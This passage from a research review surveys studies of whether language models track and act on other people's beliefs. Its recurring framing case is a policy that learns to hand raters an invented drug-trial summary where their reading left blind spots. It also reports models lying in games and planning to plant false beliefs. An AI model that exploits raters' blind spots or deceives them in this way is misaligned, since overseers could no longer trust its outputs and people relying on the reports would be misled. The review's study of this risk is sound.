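| She looks at it and visualises what is inside | not tested | 56% |

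Spelling out what "transparent" means made no difference. Saying that Anna looked at the container helped a little. When the story also said that she recognised the contents, GPT-4 scored about as well as it had on Kosinski's originals.

The last two rows test simpler explanations for the improvement. A longer story puts more words between the label and the answer, which might weaken the label's influence, but the version in which Anna recognises the label is just as long and scored only 27%. Any reference to Anna's mind could also make the model attend to it, but the sentence about visualising refers to her mind too and recovered only about half of the improvement. Pi and colleagues designed these two checks after seeing the first results, and ran them only on GPT-4 because OpenAI had by then withdrawn the version of GPT-3.5 they had used.

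These results are hard to explain by resemblance to remembered stories. Adding the sentence about recognising the contents made the altered story no more like Kosinski's originals, yet the score more than quadrupled. GPT-4 could use a fact about what Anna knew when given it, but usually failed to work it out from the scene.

That may not be a failure of theory of mind. Bloom and German objected that a child can fail the children's version for reasons unrelated to belief. Pi and colleagues make a similar point about models, but they concede that the step from looking at something to recognising it is arguably a crucial part of theory of mind. They conclude that the models do something more sophisticated than pattern matching but less robust than what people do. For modelling a rater, their concession matters more than their defence of the models, because tracking a rater's access would mostly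 involve working out from her circumstances what she has taken in.

People are not perfect on these stories either. James Strachan and colleagues compared models with human participants in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024). Their tests included false beliefs, indirect requests, irony and faux pas, according to *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026). GPT-4 matched people on false beliefs and beat them on irony. LLaMA2, a weaker open model, beat people only on faux pas. Strachan's group also tested people on the transparent-container story and, according to Pi and colleagues, found them relatively unsuccessful too.

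That makes the word "trivial" in Ullman's title less convincing. If adults often miss that Anna can see the ice cream, a model's missing it doesn't show that the model lacks something adults reliably use. This is only a partial defence of the models. GPT-4 missed it four times in five, and comparing it with people requires human scores on the same stories, which most studies of altered tasks have not collected. Not every comparison favoured GPT-4, either. Keller and Eisenmann describe one in which it scored about ten percentage points below people on every task.

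### Written reasoning and newer models

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had to answer these questions more or less at once. Nickel and colleagues tested whether room to work through the scene helps, using a larger set of alterations. They wrote seven base stories and altered them in up to ten ways, five taken from Ullman and five new, which gave 1,088 questions. In one of the new alterations, a known trickster gives the character false information. In another, the character has to work out what a present is from what her parents know she likes.

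Six open models answered each question twice, once directly and once after stating the character's belief sentence by sentence. Writing out the beliefs raised their average from 67% to 90% on the unaltered stories, but only from 50% to 54% over the whole set. Llama 3 70B, the strongest of the six, got every unaltered story right with either method, but its overall score was 62.5% when it answered directly and 70% when it wrote out the beliefs.

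The small average gain from written reasoning combines large gains on some kinds of story with large losses on others. It raised the average on the trickster stories from 36% to 61%, but lowered the average on the stories about guessing from someone's tastes from 38% to 26%. Nickel and colleagues suggest that writing out each step does harm when the answer depends on an early detail, such as the fact that a character cannot read. Any single figure here may be unreliable, because scores for one model on one alteration move in steps of about seven points or more, which implies fourteen answers or fewer. The overall drop from unaltered to altered stories is much too large to be explained by such small samples.

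All six models date from 2023 and 2024, and none was trained through reinforcement learning to reason at length, as more recent models are. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) tested four models that were: GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini. It used new stories written on Ullman's principles, because newer models may have been trained on the originals in his paper.

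Most of the alterations no longer cause trouble. In one, Jake finds a see-through shoe box labelled "nike shoes" but full of toys. GPT-5, Claude and R1 all worked out that he would expect toys, the kind of inference GPT-4 had missed 80% of the time. At least some models solved five of the alterations, which had two questions each. On those five, Claude scored ten out of ten when it reasoned before answering and seven when it did not. GPT-5 scored eight and a half, losing a full point on a story about a driver who cannot read the road sign in front of him.

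Without its reasoning step, Claude tended to make mistakes it could correct. In one story, Jake puts toys in a box, writes the label himself and then reads "nike shoes". Claude answered that Jake now believes the box contains shoes. When the researchers asked why, it changed its answer, noting that Jake had packed the box. De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more reliable at something they could already do, rather than giving them a new ability.

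Every model did poorly on two alterations. In the simpler one, Adu leaves a flower on a chest and goes to school. Lin moves it onto a suitcase and leaves too. The models were asked where Adu will look when he comes back. The intended answer is the suitcase, because the flower is sitting on top of it in plain view. All the models said the chest. In the other story, the flower moves from a clear plastic bag to an aquarium. GPT-5 got half marks on it, and the other models got none.

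In the summary of its reasoning, Claude called the flower story a "classic false belief task", as someone who suspects it used a template would expect. In the same summary, it correctly tracked who was in the room at each point but missed that Adu could see the suitcase. De Haan and colleagues think that solving the puzzle takes a mental picture of the room. Claude's answer could have come from using a template or from failing to picture the room, and a single story isn't enough to tell which.

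The intended answer is also open to question. According to the story, Adu "doesn't know what happened in the room when he was away", and a reader could reasonably take the question to be about the moment he walks in, before he has looked around. De Haan and colleagues collected no human answers, so it is unclear how many people would say "the suitcase".

### When nobody is mistaken

The transparent-bag story reveals when a model attributes a false belief to a character who has none. A simpler test for the same error is to let the character watch the object move.

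Trott and colleagues did this in half of the 192 passages described earlier. They compared the models with 613 people, each of whom had completed one passage. People gave the expected answer 82.7% of the time. The best models reached 74.5%, and the average across all 41 was 56.4%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Models with ten times as many parameters (the values set during training) were about eight percentage points more accurate. Neither the amount of training text nor tuning to follow instructions had a significant independent effect.

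Trott and colleagues also found that no model's probabilities fully accounted for people's answers. Whether the character had seen the move still helped to predict those answers after the researchers controlled for any given model's probabilities. People's answers also shifted more with what the character had seen than any model's did. Exposure to text seems to teach some sensitivity to what others know, but these models showed less of it than people. The models are small by current standards, with at most about 32 billion parameters, and Trott and colleagues say that the leading closed models might well do better.

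By contrast, the verb "thinks" pulled people towards the old place about as strongly as it pulled a typical model in the sample. A speaker who says John *thinks* the book is in the box often suggests that it isn't, since otherwise she could have said he *knows*. A model could learn that association from text without following the story.

Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, ran the same passages on 17 open models and separated the two kinds of story. Larger models did better when the character held a false belief and worse when she had seen everything. The verb contributed to this. "Thinks" raised scores on false beliefs and lowered them on true ones, while an action verb such as "goes to get" did the reverse. In OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data, this pattern emerged while the model was still learning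 from ordinary text. Instruction tuning weakened it somewhat, and further training for reasoning strengthened it.

Adults also find the true-belief passages slightly harder, but the difference is much larger in the models. Kouwenhoven and colleagues think a learnt association with false-belief stories and with the word "thinks" combines with whatever reasoning the models do, sometimes helping it and sometimes hindering it. They do not conclude that the models cannot reason about beliefs.

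The same tendency appears in stronger models. De Haan and colleagues reprint results that Hyunwoo Kim, Melanie Sclar and colleagues published in 2025 for a reworded set of Sally stories. Several of the models there can spend more or less effort on reasoning before they answer. To compare them, it helps to separate a general lean towards the old place from a response to what the character saw. Suppose that every wrong answer names the other place. The share of "old place" answers is then equal to the false-belief score when the character missed the move, and to 100 minus the true-belief score when she saw it. The gap between the two is

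gap = false-belief score + true-belief score − 100

A model that always answers "the old place" scores 100 on false-belief stories and 0 on true-belief stories, and has a gap of 0. A perfect model has a gap of 100.

| Model | False belief | True belief | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5 | 80.5 | 19 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5 | 65.5 | 28 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 90.5 | 38.5 | 29 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5 | 28.5 | 28 |
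| o1, low effort | 98.5 | 37.0 | 35.5 |
| o1, high effort | 97.0 | 49.0 | 46 |

Extra reasoning raised o3-mini's false-belief score from mediocre to nearly perfect but did not change its gap. With more effort, the model answered "the old place" more often whether or not the character had seen the move, so its gains on false-belief stories were offset by losses on stories where the character had seen it. More effort did widen the gap for the larger o1, so extra reasoning does not always just shift a model's bias. OpenAI has since released much stronger models, which these figures do not directly measure, but the figures show why a high false-belief score alone is weak evidence of belief tracking in any model.

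A model with this bias would treat a rater as having missed something when she had not. In the drug-report example, a policy with this bias would give the invented summary to raters who read the full report carefully, and they approve it only 10% of the time.

### What the newer tests find difficult

Models have little room left to improve on the traditional stories. *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on over 8,500 items of 46 kinds. Llama 2, from 2023, scored between 45% and 55%, while GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max, from late 2025, scored above 80%. On the kinds of task that earlier benchmarks had used, average accuracy on individual questions clustered between 90% and 100%.

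Models did worst on questions about perception, such as what another person can see from where she is standing. The median score was about 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, and every model tested was weak on these questions. On items based on the fable of the blind men and the elephant, where someone who relies on a single sense gets a false idea of a thing, the average was around 50%, though that includes some very weak models. Models also scored about 15 points lower on questions about beliefs about beliefs, such as what Anne thinks Sally thinks, than on questions about one person's belief.

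Pi's group found that GPT-4's missing step was in perception, and de Haan's group found that their two unsolved stories also involved perception. Three studies with different models and materials point to the same weakness, which makes it more credible than any one study could. In the study by Tong and colleagues, however, GPT-5.1 drafted many of the items before people checked them, and it was also one of the models tested. The researchers also told the models to reply with only the letter of an option, so the scores may understate what a model can do when it writes out its reasoning.

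*CoMMET* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both images and text, found near-perfect scores on fairly simple tasks but markedly lower scores when models had to explain *why* something happened. In one task about nested beliefs, most errors were on the final question, about why a character is surprised or confused. A model can say where Sally will look and still fail to connect her surprise to her earlier belief.

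### Two ideas of success

Ullman's altered stories started much of the argument. In *Re-evaluating theory of mind evaluation in large language models* (2025), he, Jennifer Hu and Felix Sosa trace a good part of it to an ambiguity. Some researchers want to know whether a model's answers match people's, while others want to know whether it reaches them by the same kind of computation, so the same result can satisfy one group and not the other.

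People also struggle with the transparent container, which counts in the models' favour if the standard is human behaviour. But if the standard is human computation, shared errors prove little, because people might overlook the transparency while the model gives a stock answer. A perfect score wouldn't show that the model reasons as people do either. Hu and her co-authors also warn that a test can demand other skills along with theory of mind, and Pi's results illustrate how such demands can hide what a model can do.

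Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) take the computational side in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*. They argue that a theory of mind is a model of how mental states cause behaviour, and that the usual benchmarks never test for one. Such a model should be coherent and work the same way across different subjects, though they don't require it to resemble a human one. This standard is more demanding than correctly answering which basket a character will look in. The language model they studied, GPT-4o, dates from 2024.

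Belief tracking, as defined at the start, falls between these standards. The model's answer has to change when the character's access to information changes, but its computation doesn't have to resemble a person's.

### What each control rules out

| Shortcut | Control that exposes it | Who used it |
|---|---|---|
| Recall the answer from training text | Write new stories, or search the training data | Kosinski; de Haan and colleagues; Kouwenhoven and colleagues |
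| Repeat the first or last place named | Use each order of mention equally often | Trott and colleagues |
| Copy the label | Open the container or make it transparent | Kosinski; Ullman |
| Choose the food that suits the container | Swap the contents and the label | Kosinski; Pi and colleagues |
| Say "the old place" in any Sally-like story | Let the character watch the move | Trott and colleagues |
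| Treat "thinks" as a sign of error | Use both verbs with true and false beliefs | Trott and colleagues |

Contamination is the hardest of these to exclude, because most developers do not publish their training data. Nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic can search the training data of GPT-5 or Claude for test stories. Even newly written stories can end up in training data once they are published, and the passages that Trott and colleagues used date from a 2023 study. Kouwenhoven and colleagues searched the training data of OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 and found none of the scenarios. The best score in Trott's sample, 74.5%, came from an OLMo 2 model, so memorising these passages does not explain it.

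Searching for copies of the test stories cannot remove the template, though. Every model's training data includes some version of the Sally story, and changing the names and objects leaves its outline intact. Only a change that keeps the outline but reverses the right answer can show whether the model relies on more than the outline.

If a model scored 100% on all 192 passages, its answers would have to depend on whether the character was there for the move, since the design gives no credit for relying on the order of the places or on the verb. That would be real but narrow evidence of belief tracking, because the rule "if she was away, say the old place, and if she was there, say the new one" would earn the same score. That rule fails when the character learns of the move in some other way, such as by a phone call or by seeing the flower on the suitcase. Ullman's alterations are most useful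 here because each adds another way someone can come to know a thing. The more of these a model handles without help, the less plausible it is that it has a separate rule for each.

By that measure, the open models of 2023 and 2024 track beliefs weakly and over a narrow range of stories. The reasoning models of 2025 handle a good deal wider range, although the evidence for them rests on one story per alteration. All of this evidence comes from answers to questions about a character. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses a different kind of test, games in which the model has to act on its view of an opponent.

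A prompt can make it easy or hard for a model to tell what a rater has seen. Stating that she stopped at page 100 helps the model in the same way that the sentence about Anna recognising the contents helped GPT-4. If the prompt says only that she read the report on a phone that fails to load tables, the model has to infer what she missed. Models of GPT-4's generation would probably have failed to make that inference more often than not.

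## Whether models act on the beliefs they can report

To exploit the fact that a rater's phone failed to load the tables, a model must work out that this happened and then change what it writes as a result. Most story tests don't test the second step, because the model only has to say what a character thinks or where she will look.

Language models can correctly report what someone believes and then answer the next question without taking that belief into account. People who can say what someone else believes usually act on that knowledge. For example, someone who knows that Sally expects the chocolate to be in the basket won't wait for her by the box.

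### Mary and the mouldy crisps

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) looked for this gap in *SimpleToM*, using 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model answers three questions: is Mary aware of the mould, will she pay or report it, and, if she paid, was that reasonable? The stories never state that the main character is unaware of the problem, so here the model has to infer that Mary cannot see through the can.

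A later version of the study covers 21 models, up to GPT-5. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

| Model | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |
| o1 | 98.6 | 58.8 | 32.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |

Every question has two options, so guessing would score 50%. GPT-4o scored 15.3%, so it usually called Mary unreasonable for buying crisps she couldn't have known were mouldy.

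Asking for step-by-step reasoning did not reliably help. In another story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o reasoned that the snake was dangerous and concluded that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control, without addressing whether he could know about the snake.

Putting the model's own answer to the first question back into the prompt helped more. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score for predicting behaviour rose from 67.0% to 96.9%, and its score for judging behaviour rose from 24.9% to 84.1%. GPT-4o improved a lot on prediction, to 82.8%, but reached only 42.2% on judgement.

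The awareness scores in the first column may be inflated, which could explain part of the gap. The main character is unaware in every story, so a model could score 100% on the first question by always answering "no". The reminder doesn't rule this out, because a model that always answers "no" would still put the right information into the prompt. Not every model answers this way, since GPT-3.5 scored only 36.5% on the same question.

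If asked, a policy with GPT-4o's profile might say that the rater never reached page 150, but it might still write its summary as if she would catch any error about that page.

### Predicting a partner and adapting to one

Predicting that Mary will pay doesn't require a model to interact with her. In *Position*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) distinguish *literal* theory of mind, the ability to predict another agent, from *functional* theory of mind, the ability to adapt to that agent. *Agentic Large Language Models* calls the difference the "Knowing-Doing Gap".

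The first is easy to score as the share of the partner's moves that a model predicts correctly. For the second, Riemer and colleagues use *regret*, the reward a model loses by not playing the best response to this particular partner:

regret = Σₜ (r*ₜ − rₜ)

Here rₜ is what the model earns in round *t*, and r*ₜ is what the best response would have earned.

Their simplest experiment is 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a partner that makes the same move every time. A win scores 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. If the partner always plays rock, the best response is to play paper every round, which scores 1 per round. A model that plays all three moves equally often scores 0 on average, so its regret is 1 per round.

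The largest Llama 2 model correctly predicted its partner's move 96.8% of the time but had a regret of 0.97 per round, about the same as playing at random. If it had played the winning reply to its own predictions, its regret would have been 0.05. Mixtral, another open model, predicted equally well and had a regret of 0.54. The researchers asked for the prediction and the move in separate prompts, so a model could choose its move without using its prediction.

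An even mix of moves is the standard game-theory answer for an unknown opponent, but it makes no sense against one who has played rock fifty times in a row. These are old models, and Riemer and colleagues found that Llama 3 did better. The more lasting parts of their work are the distinction between predicting and adapting, and the comparison with a simple learning program that stored the value of each move in a table and had a regret of only 0.08. They point out that neither predicting nor adapting requires an explicit model of the other agent's mind.

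Lombardi and Lenci (2025), in *Doing Things with Words*, found a similar weakness in simulated conversations. In one, a character asks "Can you open the window?" when the handle is broken, and the researchers vary which of the two characters knows this. GPT-4o-mini had to choose what the listener would do next, and it often chose an action that didn't fit the characters' beliefs.

### Choosing what to reveal

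A summary can win over a rater by leaving facts out. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, studied this kind of selection with a game called MindGames. A persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three proposals, say for regulating AI. Each proposal affects three things, such as safety, speed of development and public trust, which makes nine facts in all. The persuader knows all nine and cannot lie about them, while the target does not know four of them.

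In each game, the target first prefers proposal C, would prefer B if it knew everything, and prefers A, the persuader's goal, only after learning two particular facts. Suppose the target dislikes fast development and likes public trust. The persuader can win by saying that A slows development and C speeds it up. If the persuader adds that B slows development and raises public trust, the target switches to B and the persuader loses.

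The target is a bot that picks whichever proposal best suits its preferences, given what it knows. It answers truthfully when the persuader asks what it knows or wants, but never volunteers anything. In one condition the persuader sees what the target knows and wants from the start, and in the other the persuader has to ask. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with o3, a newer reasoning model from OpenAI.

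| Persuader | Target's knowledge and wishes given | Persuader has to find them out |
|---|---|---|
| People | 22% | 29% |
| o1-preview | 78% | not above chance |
| o3 | 65% | 6% |

Revealing facts at random wins at most about 7.5% of games, and the researchers used 10% as a generous estimate of chance. The study had 124 human players and about 200 games in each cell.

The models seem to fail for slightly different reasons. The earlier models asked about everything they needed, all of the target's knowledge and wishes, in no more than 23% of games, compared with about 40% for people. When the researchers made o1-preview choose on each turn between asking and revealing, it won 80% of 20 games, so it could use the answers once it had them. The newer o3 asked more questions, 4.7 a game, but it also revealed 5.3 facts when it needed to reveal only two. People asked 6.1 questions and revealed 2.5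 facts.

Moore and colleagues think o3 may have learnt associations between cues and behaviour without a causal understanding of the target. They acknowledge that weak planning, limited memory or a poor match with a bot that revealed so little could produce the same scores. The last explanation is a serious possibility, because o3 persuaded real people at least as well as human persuaders did, often without asking them much.

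The condition where the target's state is given resembles a prompt that lists which pages a rater opened and what she hopes to hear. Succeeding in 65% to 78% of those games by withholding the right facts takes considerable ability. The other condition is less like the rater's case. The policy in the drug-report example writes one summary and cannot question its rater, but it may have cues, such as a remark about her phone. The bot gives no such cues, so o3's 6% result is weak evidence about whether a model would pick them up.

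### Telling a teammate, lying to an opponent

*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) reduced the action to a single choice. The model plays a text game with a teammate, B, against C and D. It reads about a room where players put objects in containers, swap them, leave and come back. It then learns which player must name the contents of one container. A correct answer earns that player's team a point. Before that player answers, the model can tell someone what a container holds, ask someone, or pass. Telling or asking loses half a point.

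Suppose B has to say what is in a bag, and someone has replaced the apple in it with a ball. If B left before the swap, the model should tell him what is in the bag. If he saw the swap, the model should pass to avoid losing half a point. A model that always tells B scores 50%, because Ackerman used equal numbers of the two cases.

He tested 28 models released since May 2024. When they had to choose immediately, models older than GPT-5 did no better than chance, while the newest did about as well as ten human players at deciding when B needed help. When they could write out their reasoning first, even older models did well, and the best were nearly perfect.

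Two controls help to locate the difficulty for models that choose at once. In one, the model answered a question about what the players knew. In the other, the prompt replaced the story with a list of what each player knew or believed, and the model chose its action as usual. These are average scores, in per cent:

| What the model must track | Report | Act | Act, with the list |
|---|---|---|---|
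| Whether B knows the contents | 95.0 | 89.3 | 98.1 |
| What B believes | 99.7 | 64.3 | 97.4 |
| Whether the model itself is out of date | 61.5 | 53.2 | 91.9 |

The first two numbers in the middle row are far apart, but they do not measure quite the same thing. The question covers only cases where B is mistaken, while the action score also includes cases where he is right. The most common error was telling B something he already believed. A model that always treats B as mistaken would score 100% on the question but 50% on the action. This resembles the models in the previous section that answered "the old place" regardless of who had watched. The first row is a fairer comparison, and its gap is about six points.

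The list nevertheless raised the middle score by 33 points without changing the rules or payoffs. The models understood the game well enough to play it but had trouble turning the story into a usable account of what everyone believed. Reasoning models can write that account themselves, and many do.

There is also some evidence that the better models were following beliefs. Adding irrelevant events to a story made little consistent difference to models that chose immediately, but adding changes in what a player knew or believed made them perform worse, as one would expect if each change took some work to track.

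The bottom row shows the selective deficit named in the paper's title. Without written reasoning, no model did much better than chance at noticing that it had left the room itself and might have missed something. This deficit matters less for modelling a rater, because a policy can exploit what a rater missed without recognising what it has missed itself.

Lying is closer to misleading a rater. The rules allow it, and it is worth half a point when an opponent would otherwise answer correctly. Models that chose without reasoning first made the right move in only 14.8% of these cases, and in only 28.6% even when they had the list and so knew exactly what the opponent believed. They may not have seen that a lie would improve their score, or training may have discouraged lying. Models that reasoned first lied more often, and more often when it helped. The latest versions from Anthropic, OpenAI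 and Google lied less than their predecessors. Ackerman suggests this may be because the companies changed how they train a model's character.

### Arranging what someone sees

One can also change a belief without saying anything. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, gave models a list of beliefs to produce in simulated characters. The models could move objects and send characters in and out of rooms. For example, to make Liam wrongly believe that a clock was in the cupboard, a model could put it there while he watched, send him out and then move it. Harder tasks combined up to three goals or involved one character's beliefs about another's beliefs.

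Six models attempted 600 tasks, and 40 people attempted 15 each. GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% and was the only model to beat the human participants.

For every task there was also a question version, which told a ready-made story with the same outcome and asked what each character believed. To pass, a model had to answer every question correctly. On the 440 tasks that involved a false belief, the published counts work out as follows:

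| Model | Passed the questions | Passed by acting |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 10.0% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.1% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 80.9% | 36.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.7% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5 | 76.8% | 79.5% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and the two larger Claude models are much better at describing false beliefs than at creating them. GPT-5 had the lowest question score of the top four models, although it was by far the best at acting.

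GPT-5 also passed the acting version of 74 tasks whose question version it failed. Chance slips could explain this, since about 81 such tasks would be expected if its failures on the two versions were unrelated, though it might also reflect a separate practical skill. It is still odd that failing the question version does so little to predict failing the acting version. Slater and colleagues speculate that training models to act as agents may suit them better to tasks in that form. A model that acts can also choose its own route to a belief, perhaps a simpler one than in the ready-made story.

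GPT-5 could plan several steps to leave someone with a specified false belief, which is the result that matters for a policy and its rater. The setup made this much easier, because the prompt named the belief, the characters went wherever they were sent, and none of them checked the cupboard. The experiment measured what models can do when instructed, not whether they would pursue such a goal without instruction. Producing true beliefs was easier than producing false ones for all subjects, both humans and models.

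### One model of the mind or several habits

A model could do well in one of these games by learning how that game works. Muchovej and colleagues looked for something more general in GPT-4o, a *causal model* of how beliefs, desires and costs together produce behaviour. They say such a causal model should have three properties.

The first is coherence, meaning that the model combines these ingredients systematically. In the test, Jason stands next to a closed box, with a covered basket about 50 steps away. Each holds apples, oranges or both. Jason has beliefs about what is in them and likes one or both fruits, and the model must predict which container he will open. He should walk to the basket only if he thinks the box holds nothing but fruit he dislikes. The researchers tested all 243 combinations of beliefs, desires and actual contents. A formula that used beliefs, desires and distance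 matched GPT-4o's predictions better than any formula that left one out. The test is fairly easy, because the right answer is "the box" in 85% of cases.

The second property is abstractness, which means that a model should make matching predictions in different settings when the logic is the same. The researchers translated every case into a film festival, where genres replaced fruit and waiting 5 or 90 minutes for a film replaced walking. GPT-4o's predictions in the two settings had a correlation of only 0.48. The correlation was 0.78 when it inferred beliefs from actions, but 0.18 when it inferred desires.

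The third is consistency between predicting and explaining. If GPT-4o infers from Jason's walk to the basket that he likes oranges, it should also predict that a Jason who likes oranges will walk to the basket. GPT-4o can pass this test even if its inference about Jason is wrong. It fell short in both settings, even under a lenient scoring rule that accepted any inferred belief or desire that would lead to the original action.

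Muchovej and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o's social skill does not come from a theory of mind. They acknowledge that they tested only one model, in a version from May 2024. They expect other models of the time to behave similarly, but they did not test this.

Whether newer models are better depends on the test. GPT-5 is hardly better than GPT-4 at predicting what people like Mary will do (64.4% against 63.0%), and o1-preview, which is older than GPT-5, beats both. In MindGames, o3 was no better than o1-preview at finding out what a target knew. But in the two tests where a model acts inside a described scene, scores rose from chance or near zero for the older models to human level or above for the newest ones tested. None of these studies covers the strongest models now available.

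If a policy were inconsistent in the way GPT-4o is, this would matter mainly with unfamiliar raters. The policy might correctly predict what a rater who reads only part of a drug report would approve, but get it wrong for a rater who reads only part of a legal contract.

### Learning the action without the belief

In all these studies, the model can use what is in its prompt, but nothing it does in the game changes its parameters. Training on a rater's judgements does change them, and this affects what a poor score implies.

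Take rock-paper-scissors again, against a partner that always plays rock. An invented policy starts with a probability of one third for each move. At each training update, the probability of a move is multiplied by e^(0.1*r*), where *r* is the reward for that move, and the three are rescaled to add up to 1. Paper earns 1, rock 0 and scissors −1, so after *n* updates the probability of paper is

p(paper) = e^(0.1n) / (e^(0.1n) + 1 + e^(−0.1n))

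After 30 updates it is 95%. The calculation does not predict what the partner will do. The policy might answer a question about the partner's next move at random and still win nearly every round.

The invented trial result in the drug-report example can become common in the same way, even in a policy that fails every question about what half-readers know. *SimpleToM* and MindGames measure what a model can work out for itself, but training can reinforce outputs that fit raters' blind spots without the model working out what those blind spots are. A low score on either benchmark is therefore no evidence that this won't happen.

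If the partner switches to scissors, the trained policy keeps playing paper and loses until further training corrects it. Telling it about the switch helps only if it can use a fact about its partner to choose a different move. Llama 2 failed to do this, but GPT-5 can in simple rooms. The low scores are evidence against the claim that a model like GPT-4o, answering immediately, could plan an output around a rater unlike any it had trained on. They are much weaker evidence against the same claim about a model that first writes out who knows what.

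## How belief tracking works inside language models

A correct answer does not show how the model reached it, and altering the story rules out only the shortcuts that the test's designer thought of. Researchers who have the model's parameters can also look for the computation that produces the answer and change it. If changing the model's internal record of what Sally saw changes where it says she will look, the model is probably not just repeating the last place named.

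This work needs open models, so most of the evidence comes from models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, and none comes from inside the strongest commercial models.

### Reading activations and swapping them

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and processes them through a few dozen layers. At each layer, every token has a list of several thousand numbers called its activations. Components called attention heads copy information only from earlier tokens to later ones. The model predicts the next token from the activations of the last one.

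To build a probe, researchers run the model on many stories, record activations at one point, and train a simple classifier to predict something from them, such as whether Sally thinks the chocolate is in the basket. If the classifier also works on new stories, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it.

Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in particular activations. Researchers run the model on two stories that differ in one respect, copy the activations at one token and layer from one run into the other, and check whether the answer changes. *Agentic Large Language Models* contrasts patching, which supports causal claims, with probing, which finds correlations.

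A successful swap, or patch, shows that an activation contributes to a behaviour in a particular setup, but it does not explain the model's whole algorithm, as *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) cautions, citing Heimersheim and Nanda. *Weight Patching* (2026) adds that the results depend on how researchers alter the input and which output they measure.

### Probing for two points of view

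Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, used probes on Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. In one of their stories, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. The researchers added a statement, such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk", and recorded the output *x* of each attention head at the last token. They then trained probes of the form

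p = σ(w·x + b)

where σ is the logistic function from earlier, and training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. One probe predicted whether the statement was true, and another predicted whether Noor would believe it.

Many attention heads indicated whether the statement was true. Most did no better than guessing on Noor's belief, but a group in the middle layers reached over 80% accuracy.

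The oat-milk statement agrees with Noor's belief if she missed the swap and contradicts it if she saw the swap, so working out her belief takes both the statement and the sentence about what she saw. A probe of this kind can only add up evidence, so it could not combine the two cues unless the model had already combined them, at least in part.

Zhu and colleagues then tried steering, which means pushing activations along a chosen direction while the model answers:

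x′ = x + αsθ

Here θ is a direction taken from a probe, *s* is how much activations normally vary along it, and α sets the strength of the push. The model had to choose what Noor believes. These are Mistral-7B's scores, in per cent:

| Direction of the push | She saw the change | She missed it | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No push | 95 | 33 | 31 |
| Random | 97 | 33 | 32 |
| "She believes it" | 96 | 30 | 29 |
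| "It is not true" | 84 | 49 | 41 |
| "She believes it and it is not true" | 85 | 66 | 58 |

The last column matters most, because a model gets both versions right only if its answer changes with what Noor saw. That score nearly doubled, while a random push of the same kind had no effect. Pushing towards Noor's belief alone had no effect either, perhaps because the model's much stronger signal about the truth outweighed the push.

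The result was weaker in DeepSeek-7B, another open model. The same kind of push raised its score on the false-belief versions from 47% to 74%, but the share of stories it got right in both versions rose only from 37% to 38%. That looks more like a general bias towards the untrue option, like the one o3-mini showed when it reasoned for longer. Directions found with belief questions also helped modestly on questions about what the character would *do*, raising the share of stories Mistral got right in both versions from 26% to 33%.

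Steering shows that these directions can influence an answer, but not how the model normally gets from "Noor does not see her coworker" to "oat milk".

### How a model looks up Carla's drink

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, tried to trace that whole path. Their main subject was the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, which has 80 layers. Filling in their template gives a story like this one:

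Bob and Carla are working in a busy restaurant. Bob grabs an opaque bottle and fills it with beer. Then Carla grabs an opaque cup and fills it with coffee. What does Carla believe the cup contains?

The right answer is "coffee". If the question were what Carla believes the *bottle* contains, the right answer would be "unknown", since she did not see Bob fill it. On the researchers' account, the model finds "coffee" in four steps:

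1. It labels things by order of appearance. Bob is the first character and Carla the second, the bottle is the first object and the cup the second, and beer and coffee are the first and second drinks. The labels for characters and objects sit at their own words in layers 20 to 34.
2. It binds the labels together. By layers 33 to 38, the activations at the word "coffee" contain the labels "second character" and "second object" next to coffee's own label, "second drink". The word "beer" has the matching set for Bob.
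3. When the question arrives, the model copies the labels for Carla and the cup to the last token. Attention heads match them against the labels at each drink and bring back "second drink", which stays at the last token until about layer 52.
4. Between layers 52 and 56, the model uses "second drink" to fetch the word itself, "coffee".

The researchers call each of these retrievals a *lookback*. The model keeps one copy of a label beside the information it may need and another at the place where it needs it, then matches the two copies to retrieve the information. They suggest that the model works this way because it reads text in one direction and has to label information before it reaches the question, so it helps to use labels that work for any question that might follow.

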